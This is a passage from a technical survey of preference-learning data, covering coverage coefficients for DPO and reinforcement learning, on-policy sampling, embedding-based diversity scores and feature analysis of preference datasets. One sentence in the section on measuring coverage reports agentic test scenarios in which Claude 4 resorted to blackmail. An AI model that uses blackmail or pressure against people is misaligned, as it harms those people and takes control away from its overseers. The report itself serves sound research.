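Theorists also call such ratios concentrability coefficients, and some versions replace the maximum with an average. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the average ratio over the ideal model's own responses. In the small case, that average is about 41 if we treat the trained model as the ideal one.

Coverage is global if one bound holds for every possible model, including a model that always gives the source's least likely response. There are roughly 10^51 possible ten-token responses, so the least likely has a probability of at most about 10^-51, and the global coefficient is at least about 10^51. Partial coverage requires a bound only for models within some KL distance of the reference model. Song and colleagues take the reference model to be the source of the data.

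Limiting the KL distance doesn't by itself keep the ratio small. In the small case, the KL distance is only 0.88 if the other replies keep their relative proportions. At the same distance, a reply that the trained model gives 1% of the time could have a ratio of more than 10^38. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially, so they have to assume separately that it stays reasonable near the reference model.

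### A good fit on the data and a bad model

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee, while reinforcement learning can manage with partial coverage. Their counterexample for DPO has one prompt and three possible replies. The numbers here are for illustration:

1. The reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The true reward of A is 0.1 higher than that of B, and β is 0.1.
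2. By the formula from which DPO is derived, the ideal model gives A 73% of the time, B 27%, and C never.
3. Now take a model that gives A 66% of the time, B 24% and C 10%. The rewards that DPO reads off its probabilities for A and B are each 0.01 too low, so the mean squared error over the data is just 0.0001.
4. The reference probability of C is zero, so the KL distance is infinite. The objective, reward minus β times KL, is therefore minus infinity, however good or bad C is.

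The DPO loss is the same for both models because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and that ratio doesn't differ between them.

The penalty is infinite only because a probability was set to exactly zero, which real language models don't do. If the reference probability of C were 10^-50, C would add about 11 to the KL distance and lower the objective by about one point. The more practical worry is that one answer in ten is now of a kind nobody compared.

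Reinforcement learning avoids this by estimating the KL penalty from fresh samples of the new model's responses, which it needs because the KL distance is an average over those responses. If the model starts to write C, C appears in the samples and receives a large penalty. The samples need no human labels. In DPO, C never enters the loss because it isn't in the dataset.

Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −*R′* and *R′*, the best model under those scores is within a KL distance of 2*R′*/β from the reference model. Its shortfall on the true objective is then at most a constant times the partial coverage coefficient times the reward model's root mean squared error. DPO has a bound of the same form, but with the global coefficient. The partial coefficient is a large improvement on the global one, but it can still be enormous. With scores between −1 and 1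 and β = 0.1, the best model can make a reply up to e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as the reference model does.

They also used this argument to build a method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which supplements the ordinary DPO loss with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with two Pythia models. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL distance fell from 69 with DPO to 49 with HyPO, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that their theory may therefore leave out some of reinforcement learning's benefits, such as better generalization by the reward model.

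Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce a model like the one in the counterexample. The proof shows only that such a model fits the data. One of Song and colleagues' own simulations partly answers this objection. They gave each of 500 responses its own score and labeled comparisons among only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the half it had no information about. In the "No" and "Never" experiment of Razin and colleagues, training also moved probability to an answer that was not in the preference data, so the effect occurs at least in small settings.

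Even good coverage is not always enough. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three replies whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that gives each a third of the time. No model can make a reply more than three times as likely as the reference model does, so even global coverage is excellent. But the model being trained has a single adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, DPO raises the parameter to fit them. With β = 1, the probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. The best reply becomes the least likely, even though every label was sound. This doesn't contradict the bound for DPO, which assumes a close fit over the whole data source. Language models have billions of parameters, but still far fewer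 than there are possible responses, so a similar conflict can occur in them.

### When a dataset covers responses it doesn't contain

The density ratio treats every response as unrelated to the others, whereas a reward model can apply what it learned from one response to another. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) therefore uses a generalized coverage coefficient, which compares errors instead of probabilities. It is the smallest *C* such that, for every model π under consideration,

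$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\big[\Delta_\pi(x,y)^2\big]\;\le\;C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\Delta_\pi(x,y)^2\big].$$

Here π\* is the ideal model and Δ_π is the error in the reward implied by π, after subtracting each reward's average over the data source. Both sides also average over prompts.

For example, suppose the source writes replies with a warmth of 1 or 2, equally often, and the ideal model always writes replies with a warmth of 3. The density ratio is infinite. If the reward is linear in warmth and our estimate of the weight is off by *e*, then, measured from the average warmth of 1.5, the error is *e*/2 in size for both labeled kinds of reply and 3*e*/2 for the unlabeled kind. The squared error is nine times as large for the unlabeled kind, so the generalized coefficient is 9.

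That number is only as trustworthy as the assumption of linearity. People may like some warmth and dislike a lot of it, and we can't tell from labels on the first two levels where the preference reverses. Still, shared features have a large effect in simulations. Song and colleagues described 100 responses with 16 features each and labeled comparisons among 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among the 50.

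*Beyond RLHF* also uses this coefficient to compare training methods. For an objective similar to DPO, the bound on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{C_\Pi\,\ln|\Pi|}{n},$$

where |Π| is the number of language models under consideration and *n* the number of pairs. For an objective similar to reinforcement learning, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\ln|\Pi|+C_{\mathcal R}\,\ln|\mathcal R|}{n},$$

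where |𝓡| is the number of reward models (both leave out a common scale parameter). In the second bound, poor coverage multiplies only the term for the reward model, because the language model then learns from its own samples. This helps if reward models form a smaller and simpler class than language models, which is plausible but remains an assumption.

The measurements in *Beyond RLHF* support this theory. On the Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a KL distance of 64 and a win rate of 47% after DPO, compared with a distance of 25 and a win rate of 72% after reinforcement learning. The distances depend partly on how the researchers set the penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate coverage as the cause.

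### Sampling again from the new model

Developers can also improve coverage by collecting data in rounds, each time using responses written by the model being trained. Such data is called on-policy. If the relevant reply makes up 0.1% of the model's responses, the first 10,000 responses contain about ten examples of it. If training on them raises that share to 1%, the next 10,000 contain about a hundred.

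*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this process for DPO. Each round samples pairs of responses from the current model, gets them labeled, and minimizes the DPO loss on the new batch. The paper measures coverage by how much the responses vary in each direction of feature space. The current model covers the ideal model with coefficient *C* if the ideal model's variance is at most *C* times the current model's in every direction. *C*(*r*) is the largest such coefficient among models whose parameters are within distance *r* of the ideal model's.

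Up to constants and logarithms, one round with *n* pairs reduces the distance from *r_k* to

$$r_{k+1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Suppose that *C*(*r*) = e^(2*r*), the crudest bound in the paper, and that we start at a distance of 3 and collect 400 pairs per round. The coefficient is about 403 in the first round, 7.5 in the second and 1.3 in the third. Ignoring constants, the distance falls to about 1.0, then 0.14, then 0.06. Drawing all 1,200 pairs from the original model would give a distance of about 0.58.

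The main theorem makes this comparison precise. To get within ε of the ideal model, an offline method needs at least on the order of *C*/ε² pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs only about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where *R* bounds the initial distance and *C* is the coefficient at that distance. The first batch must still contain on the order of *C* pairs. If the starting model practically never writes the relevant reply, sampling from it again won't help, because there is nothing for the first round to reinforce.

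The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the ideal model belongs to a class with fixed, known features. The ideal model's responses must also vary along every feature direction, and coverage must worsen with distance in a regular way. Kim and colleagues propose removing the dependence on initial coverage by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution that spreads responses across the features. In theory, two rounds are then enough. Constructing that distribution requires solving an optimization problem over possible responses for every prompt, and their main experiments don't test this method.

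In those experiments, on-policy DPO improved a 1.4-billion-parameter summarizer over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data leveled off early and then got worse. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three on-policy rounds gave a length-adjusted win rate of 45.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, and three offline passes gave 41.3%. Kim and colleagues measured win rates and reward scores but not coverage, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that coverage explains the gains. In the summarization test, the on-policy runs also used five times as many labeled pairs, which could account for some of the gain.

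Tang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test two years earlier. They saved every pair that an on-policy run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them offline. This model had the same data as the on-policy one, including the late responses. If coverage explained the advantage of on-policy training, the gap should have closed. It barely narrowed on three of the four datasets, though it nearly closed on the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance.

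So on-policy training has some benefit besides coverage, plausibly because of timing. When training accidentally makes a bad reply more likely, the current model soon generates it, and training on the new labels makes it less likely again. In a shuffled dataset, the corrective pair may have come too early, or the new model may make a mistake that the old one never made.

Tang and colleagues trained their preference model on the same original dataset that the offline method used, so their on-policy labels contained no new judgments from the stand-in for people. Sampling new responses helps the language model learn the preferences that the preference model has already inferred. It adds information about people's preferences only if people, or some other independent source, judge the new responses.

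### What a developer can measure

When the labeled responses come from a model whose probabilities the developer can read, the developer can easily calculate the log ratio for any response by subtracting its log-probability under that model from its log-probability under the trained model. Averaging this ratio over many responses sampled from the trained model estimates the KL distance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that this is not generally possible when the probabilities of the data source are unknown, for example because people wrote the responses.

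The maximum ratio is much harder to estimate. No sample includes every possible response, so the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound. That ratio also tends to be very large for harmless reasons, because ratios multiply from token to token. The average log ratio of 69 that Song and colleagues measured for DPO corresponds to a typical ratio of about 10^30. For a summary of the maximum length, 53 tokens, that is a factor of less than four per token. A consistent change of wording that no user would care about could produce it.

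Chen and colleagues propose a more informative summary, the coverage profile, which is the share of responses whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold *N*. In the small case, 20% of the trained model's responses have a ratio above 100. The KL distance limits this share to at most KL/(ln *N* − 1), or 24% here. Chen and colleagues developed the profile to study pretraining. In tests on a graph-reasoning task, it predicted better than KL whether at least one of many attempts would succeed.

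A developer can get closer to behavior by sorting responses into kinds and comparing how often each model produces each kind. If 10,000 responses from the data source include ten refusals and 10,000 from the trained model include 2,000, the estimated ratio is 200, with a standard error of roughly a third of that because the source gave only ten refusals. If the source gave none, its true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, so we could say only that the ratio is probably above 670. The comparison also covers only the kinds of response that someone thought to count.

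A different approach is to estimate what share of the trained model's responses lies outside the labeled data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next token in the responses of a preference dataset. They called a response unsupported if any of its tokens had zero probability under the network's predictions. The share of unsupported responses grew during reinforcement learning. The reward model agreed with a stronger model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones, not far above chance. Networks rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the measured share depends on a cutoff, but the drop in agreement suggests that the distinction is useful.

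Simpler distance measures can mislead. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far responses were from the average training example in a reward model's internal representation. Training with a higher β in DPO produced responses closer to that average, yet the reward models' uncertainty about those responses rose. A response can be close to the average of a varied dataset without being close to any example in it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead trains several reward models on different parts of the data and uses the spread of their scores as a warning sign. This is practical, but Dai and colleagues caution that the models may all make the same mistake, which would leave the spread small.

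These comparisons all hold the prompts fixed, so they can look good even if whole situations are missing from the data. Accounting for the prompts means multiplying each ratio by the prompt's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the data. The result is infinite for a situation that never occurs in the data, such as the agentic scenarios in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts outside the reward model's data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse. Its developers therefore used only prompts from the preference dataset at that stage, and left mathematics and competitive programming to later stages that check answers automatically.

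## What do embedding-based diversity scores measure?

Developers often check whether a dataset's prompts or responses are varied enough by calculating a diversity score from embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts so that similar ones are close together.

### From texts to a number

The developer first chooses whether each text will be a prompt, a response, or both joined together. An embedding model then turns each text into a vector, and a formula turns the set of vectors into a score.

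The vectors leave out much of the information in a text. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, embedded only the first 256 tokens of each text, so a response with a safety warning after 300 tokens would get the same vector as an otherwise identical response without the warning. The embedding model's training also affects which texts get similar vectors. When Su and colleagues used a model trained to recognize writing style, the scores could not track differences in topic.

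Most formulas start from the cosine similarity *s_ij* of texts *i* and *j*, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if the vectors are perpendicular. The distance is *d_ij* = 1 − *s_ij*. The simplest score for *n* texts is the mean pairwise distance:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}.$$

The log-determinant uses the matrix *K* of all the similarities:

$$\log\det(K+\varepsilon I).$$

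The determinant of *K* is the squared volume of the box that has the vectors as its edges. Two nearly identical vectors make this box almost flat. If two texts are exact duplicates, or if there are more texts than numbers in each vector, the volume is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The small constant ε, often 10⁻⁶, keeps the logarithm finite.

For cluster entropy, an algorithm first sorts the texts into clusters. If *p_k* is the share of texts in cluster *k*, the score is

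$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is highest when all clusters are equally full.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that needs no clusters. We divide the similarity matrix by *n*, so that its eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1, and calculate

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is an effective number of distinct texts. Suppose four texts form two unrelated pairs of identical texts. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0.69, and the score is 2. If three texts are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75. Four unrelated texts have four eigenvalues of 1/4 and a score of 4.

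| Four texts | Mean pairwise distance | Log-determinant (ε = 10⁻⁶) | Cluster entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | −26.2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | −26.5 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Four unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Four paraphrases, each 0.01 from the others | 0.01 | −12.4 | 0 | 1.05 |

The cluster entropies are calculated assuming that each unrelated text gets its own cluster and the paraphrases share one. The log-determinant is higher for four paraphrases of one sentence than for two pairs of duplicates on unrelated topics, because exact duplicates lower it so much. The other three scores are higher for the duplicate pairs.

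*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For three identical texts and one different text, the score is 1.87 at order 0.5, 1.6 at order 2, and 1.33 at infinite order. At order 2, the formula is the same as the participation ratio, the simple effective rank that we calculated for the information matrix. However, the information matrix uses the difference between the vectors of the two responses in each pair, whereas a diversity score usually uses the vector of each text separately.

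### Variety, balance and disparity

Diversity can mean several things even when the embeddings are good. Su and colleagues divide it into three parts, following research on science and technology policy. Variety is the number of categories in the data, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

One study sorts the 21 embedding-based measures it tested into four families. Distance-based measures combine the distances between texts, and geometry-based measures describe the cloud of vectors by properties such as its volume. Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi score, describe how evenly the vectors are distributed, usually with an entropy. Graph-based measures connect the texts in a network and summarize it.

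The test for each component used sequences of five datasets in which only that component increased, to see whether each measure put the five in the right order. Every dataset had 10,000 items. One version used simulated vectors, and the other used sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as the categories. In the disparity test, for example, each dataset had 50 topics, spread over 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader domains.

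Six of the 21 measures had average rank correlations of at least 0.9 for all three components in the main simulation, with little variation between repetitions. None met this standard on Wikipedia, where a manual check found that about 18% of the sentences were unrelated to their assigned topic. No measure responded to only one component, so we can't tell from a rise in a score which component changed.

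Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used of the measures, was among the six in the main simulation, but its average correlation fell by about half on Wikipedia. The Vendi score and graph entropy beat it on every component in both versions. This may be partly because mean pairwise distance hardly changes once a dataset has several topics. If 10,000 texts are split evenly among ten unrelated topics, their mean pairwise distance is 0.90, and with fifty topics it is 0.98. The Vendi score rises from 10 to 50 in this idealized case. With real topics, small differences in the distances between them can easily hide a change from 0.90 to 0.98.

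Su and colleagues recommend different measures for different components:

| Component | What changed over the five datasets | Recommended measure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | From 10 to 50 topics | Average distance to the nearest other text, or the total length of the shortest network that connects all texts |
| Balance | From one topic with half of the items to equal shares for all topics | Graph entropy |
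| Disparity | 50 topics from 10 to 50 domains | Total length of the shortest connecting network |

Disparity was the hardest component to measure. Even the recommended measure reached an average correlation of only 0.70 across three embedding models.

Graph entropy was the best measure overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. To calculate it, we take the distances from one text to all the others, divide them by their sum, compute the entropy of these shares, and add up the results for all texts. Its lead depends somewhat on the embedding model. On disparity, it scored 0.80 with the main model but 0.50 with Qwen3, a larger model.

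Another weakness of graph entropy is that it depends only on the ratios between distances. Four paraphrases that are all 0.01 apart have the same graph entropy, about 4.39, as four unrelated texts that are equally far from each other. The benchmark could not reveal this because it never shrinks all the distances together. Anyone who uses graph entropy should also check the typical distance between texts. Graph entropy also grows with the number of texts, so it can only compare datasets of the same size.

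### Coverage needs a target

Coverage is relative to a target, so measuring it requires a second set of texts, such as a sample of prompts from real use or a collection of dangerous requests. A dataset whose prompts range over cooking, sport, history and programming can have a high Vendi score without containing anything close to a question about medication. Two hundred rewordings of one question about ibuprofen would have a score barely above 1, yet they would cover a target made up of such questions.

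The most direct measure of coverage is the share of target prompts that have a training example within a set distance *r*. For *m* target prompts *t_j* and training examples *x_i*, this is

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\#\big\{j:\min_i d(t_j,x_i)\le r\big\}.$$

Adding data can never lower this share, because a new example can only reduce the distance to the nearest example or leave it unchanged. But adding many copies of one text lowers most diversity scores.

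The share depends heavily on *r*. Suppose five target prompts have their nearest training examples at distances of 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.40. Coverage is then 20% at *r* = 0.1, 60% at *r* = 0.2, and 80% at *r* = 0.3. We can't determine from the data which of these distances is close enough for training to carry over.

A distance cutoff that works for one embedding model may also be useless for another. Yang and colleagues embedded texts from the same pool with two language models. The average distance between random texts was 0.634 with Llama-3-8B but only 0.230 with Qwen-2.5-7B. A cutoff of 0.3 is therefore fairly strict with Llama, but with Qwen almost every target would count as covered. For a method that skips texts too similar to those already chosen, the researchers had to set the threshold at 0.3 for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen.

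Facility location avoids a cutoff by averaging how similar each target is to its nearest training example. In this average, small improvements on many ordinary prompts can outweigh a complete gap on a few dangerous ones, so we should check the lowest similarities separately. Cluster entropy can also measure coverage if the clusters come from a target set. Yang and colleagues, for example, sorted their whole pool of about 396,000 texts into 1,000 clusters and measured how evenly each smaller dataset was spread over them.

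However we choose the distance, prompts that are close together can call for different behavior. Someone who wants to avoid an overdose and someone who wants to take one may ask nearly the same question about ibuprofen, but the right responses differ. A prompt can also have a close neighbor in the training data whose two responses don't differ in the respect we care about.

### Do higher scores go with better models?

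Yang and colleagues built 53 datasets of 10,000 instructions and responses each and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on every one. They then correlated 11 existing diversity measures with the models' general quality, as judged by GPT-4 on the chat benchmarks MT-bench and AlpacaEval. They repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Qwen-2.5-7B.

NovelSum is a proposed diversity measure that adds up how much each text differs from the others. It gives more weight to a text's closest neighbors and increases distances in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where similar-looking texts can still contain different information.

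In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study of reasoning, with over 300 training runs, and measured performance on unseen benchmarks in mathematics and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Their own measure, G-Vendi, is a Vendi score that uses gradients instead of embeddings. It represents each training example by the direction in which training on that example would change a small language model's parameters. Examples that would change the model in the same way count as similar, even if they are about different things.

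| Measure | Chat quality, Llama | Chat quality, Qwen | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 | – | – |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | – | – |
| G-Vendi | – | – | 0.90 | 0.89 |

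The chat columns come from Yang and colleagues, who averaged two kinds of correlation. The other two columns are rank correlations from Jung and colleagues. Results can depend heavily on the model, as they do for facility location. With Qwen, the selection method that produced the best chat models had one of the lowest facility location scores.

The high correlations in the chat columns probably overstate how useful the scores are. Nearly half of the 53 datasets contained deliberately repeated texts, in the most extreme case one text repeated 10,000 times. A measure can get a high correlation partly by detecting this repetition, which a developer would normally remove. Mean pairwise distance doesn't detect it reliably. For 100 texts repeated 100 times each, it averaged 0.634, the same as for 10,000 random texts, although training on the repeated texts gave a much worse model.

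NovelSum is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling one of its two exponents lowers the correlation on Llama from 0.97 to 0.81, and doubling the other lowers it to 0.76. Using the measure to choose data provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues selected 10,000 texts to maximize NovelSum, and a model trained on them scored 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5 for random selection. This gain is modest, but it was larger than the gain from any other selection method they tried.

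Jung and colleagues showed that embedding-based diversity scores can favor varied topics over varied reasoning, even when varied reasoning produces a better model. They generated two sets of math problems. The first started from 10,000 example problems and used only 100 personas (descriptions of an imagined person that shape a problem's setting), so its reasoning was varied but its topics were narrow. The second started from 100 examples and used 10,000 personas. A model trained on 10,000 problems from the first set scored 54.8 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for a model trained on 10,000 from the second. The Vendi score of the embeddings was higher for the second set (24.5 versus 22.0), while G-Vendi was higher for the first.

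Mean pairwise distance did about as well as the embedding Vendi score in three of the four columns, but worse on the benchmark of Su and colleagues. They caution that a measure can correlate with performance because it reflects something other than diversity. Response length could be one such factor. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with 0.42 for the best measure of instruction diversity.

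### More prompts or more responses?

The studies so far used demonstrations, with one response per instruction. In a preference dataset, a developer can also add diversity by collecting more responses to the same prompt. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared using more prompts with collecting more responses per prompt, drawing the prompts from HH-RLHF. They kept the total at 48,000 ranked responses and used 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. A separate reward model scored the trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness.

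| Prompts × responses | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 50.1 | 57.0 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 51.0 | 57.3 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 51.4 | 59.2 |

These results come from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a method that learns from the whole ranking. Adding responses also worked better than adding prompts with a budget of 6,000. When GPT-4 compared outputs from a larger model, it preferred the versions trained on more responses. The harmlessness scores measure a safety outcome, but the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so the scores don't show how the model behaves in new situations.

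The experiment favors longer rankings because they yield more comparisons for the same budget. A ranking of two responses contains one comparison and a ranking of four contains six, so the budget gives 24,000 comparisons in the first row and 72,000 in the last. This is a real advantage if ranking four responses takes people only twice as long as ranking two, but it may take longer. Here a reward model did the ranking, so people's time was not an issue. More responses also helped when the researchers trained only on the top-ranked response to each prompt, so some of the gain must come from a better top response rather than from more comparisons.

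Song, Yu and colleagues also found that performance rose linearly with a measure of prompt diversity, the share of distinct two-word sequences multiplied by the square root of the number of prompts. Because the formula includes the number of prompts, much of the relationship may reflect dataset size. When they held the size at 12,000 prompts and chose half of them for diversity, the measure rose from 18.9 to 19.8. The reward score rose in five of six comparisons, by less than one point each time.

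Two other studies found different effects of diversity on safety. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on a more varied set of its own failures made it more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), diversity meant training on text from several models instead of one. This reduced harmful outputs when the source models were small, but with larger source models it sometimes increased harmful responses to jailbreaks. Neither result shows whether an embedding score calculated before training would have predicted the model's safety. In a more direct test, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that embeddings of value descriptions poorly predicted how training on one value affects others.

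### The same texts in different pairs

Suppose we have four replies to the student with the late assignment. Two are polite and two are rude, and in each group one is long and one is short. There are three ways to divide the four replies into two pairs. If we write each difference as (politeness, length), with 1 for polite or long and 0 for rude or short, we get:

| Pairs | Differences | What labels can reveal |
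|---|---|---|
| Long polite with long rude, short polite with short rude | (1,0) and (1,0) | Politeness |
| Long polite with short polite, long rude with short rude | (0,1) and (0,1) | Length |
| Long polite with short rude, short polite with long rude | (1,1) and (1,−1) | Both |

All three datasets contain the same texts, so any score based on the embeddings of individual texts is the same for all three. The second dataset would give no information about politeness however many labels we collected, because it never pairs a polite reply with a rude one. Reversing every label wouldn't change the diversity score either, although it would train the opposite preference. PRISM has a similar problem on a larger scale, because its responses are diverse but rarely contrast traditional values with others.

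A ranking of all four replies contains every pair, so it includes both contrasts. This may be one reason more responses per prompt helped in the HH-RLHF experiment.

Results on DPO also suggest that contrasts matter more than the number of different prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* that a prompt can produce only a small update if the model's preferences between responses to that prompt vary little. In an experiment with UltraFeedback's human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. The other 90% must have added many different prompts, which an embedding score would have counted.

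Gradients could fix part of this problem. Jung and colleagues calculated them for single texts, but the DPO gradient of a pair depends on the difference between its two responses. If the reward is linear in politeness and length, a Vendi score of these gradients would be 1 for the first two datasets in the table and 2 for the third, which contains two contrasts. However, the score would be the same for a dataset about politeness as for one about length. To find out which contrasts a dataset contains, we have to examine the differences themselves, for example by embedding the difference between the two responses in each pair.

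## Which differences between responses does a dataset contain?

A label carries information only about how the two responses in a pair differ. For example, both replies to the student with the late assignment mention a professor, so a reward model can't learn from any label on that pair to favor or avoid mentions of professors. To find out what a reward model can learn from a dataset, we need to list how the responses in each pair differ.

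Comparing all the chosen responses with all the rejected ones can hide differences within pairs. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, both groups refuse about 72–73% of the time, and their mean lengths are 956 and 940 characters. The nearly equal refusal rates could mean that the two responses in a pair almost always both refuse or both comply, or that many pairs contain one refusal and one answer, and labelers chose each about equally often. Only in the second case would the dataset have enough of these mixed pairs to measure a preference about refusal, and even then it would show no overall preference.

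### From embeddings to named contrasts

Movva and colleagues list contrasts in three steps, and only the last step uses the labels.

One method embeds each response as a vector of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one vector from the other, which mostly cancels the topic both responses share. A sparse autoencoder, trained separately for each dataset, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features. Only about four features are nonzero for any one pair, on the assumption that two responses differ in a few respects out of many possible ones. A feature's value is positive if response A shows it more and negative if response B does.

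The second step names the features. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and proposes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model receives only the description and marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

In the third step, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

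$$\Pr(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell).$$

Here *z_j* is the value of feature *j*, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and longer answers tend to have features such as headings and lists. The researchers convert β_j into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has the feature than when B has it. The order of A and B is random, so a change of −31 points for refusals in LMArena means a refusal wins about 35% of the time against an equally long response that doesn't refuse.

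*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies nearly the same procedure to the preferences of AI judges.

### Seven datasets

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset by asking one model for deliberately different answers. The Reddit data consists of comments with upvotes, and Tulu 3 is a mixture that developers use to train open models.

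| Dataset | Features with a reliable description (of 32) | Of these, how many predict the choice | Largest effect on win rate | Share of a reward model's predictive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | Refuses the request: −31 | 93% |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Gives an informative answer of several sentences: +44 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Uses prose instead of lists: −48 | 70% |
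| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Gives concise, direct advice: +31 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Complies with violent or illegal requests: −14 (three others tie) | 30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Fulfills a harmful request: −34 | – |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | Uses coherent, fluent language: +43 | – |

Some contrasts are common but hardly affect the choice. A quarter of LMArena pairs differ in whether the response is brief and free of explanation, but this difference changes the win rate by only one point. Community Alignment has the most expressed preferences, but it is also the largest dataset, which makes small effects easier to detect.

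The last column compares the features with a fine-tuned reward model by how well each predicts labels, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). The features average 0.672 and the reward model averages 0.766. Averaged over the five datasets, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of what the full embedding differences achieve.

The features do poorly on HH-RLHF compared with the average. The reward model has an AUC of 0.789 there, the embedding differences 0.647, and the features 0.587. About half of the predictable signal is therefore lost before the autoencoder is applied, either because the embeddings leave it out or because a linear formula can't express it. A developer who read only the 24 descriptions for HH-RLHF would miss most of what a reward model learns from the dataset.

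Some of the people who labeled Community Alignment also explained why they chose a response, and the procedure never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. So the features seem to capture at least some of the reasons for people's choices.

### Who writes the responses

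Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, to start a conversation about values, but the two datasets contain different contrasts between responses. PRISM's responses often differ in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options or whether they are optimistic or critical. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' different ways of sampling responses.

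Sampling can also introduce contrasts that nobody wanted. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study a cheap method in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. The label then depends only on which model wrote the response. Suppose the larger model uses some formatting marker in a share *p_c* of its responses and the smaller one in a share *p_r*. Someone who sees only whether the marker is present can guess the label with accuracy

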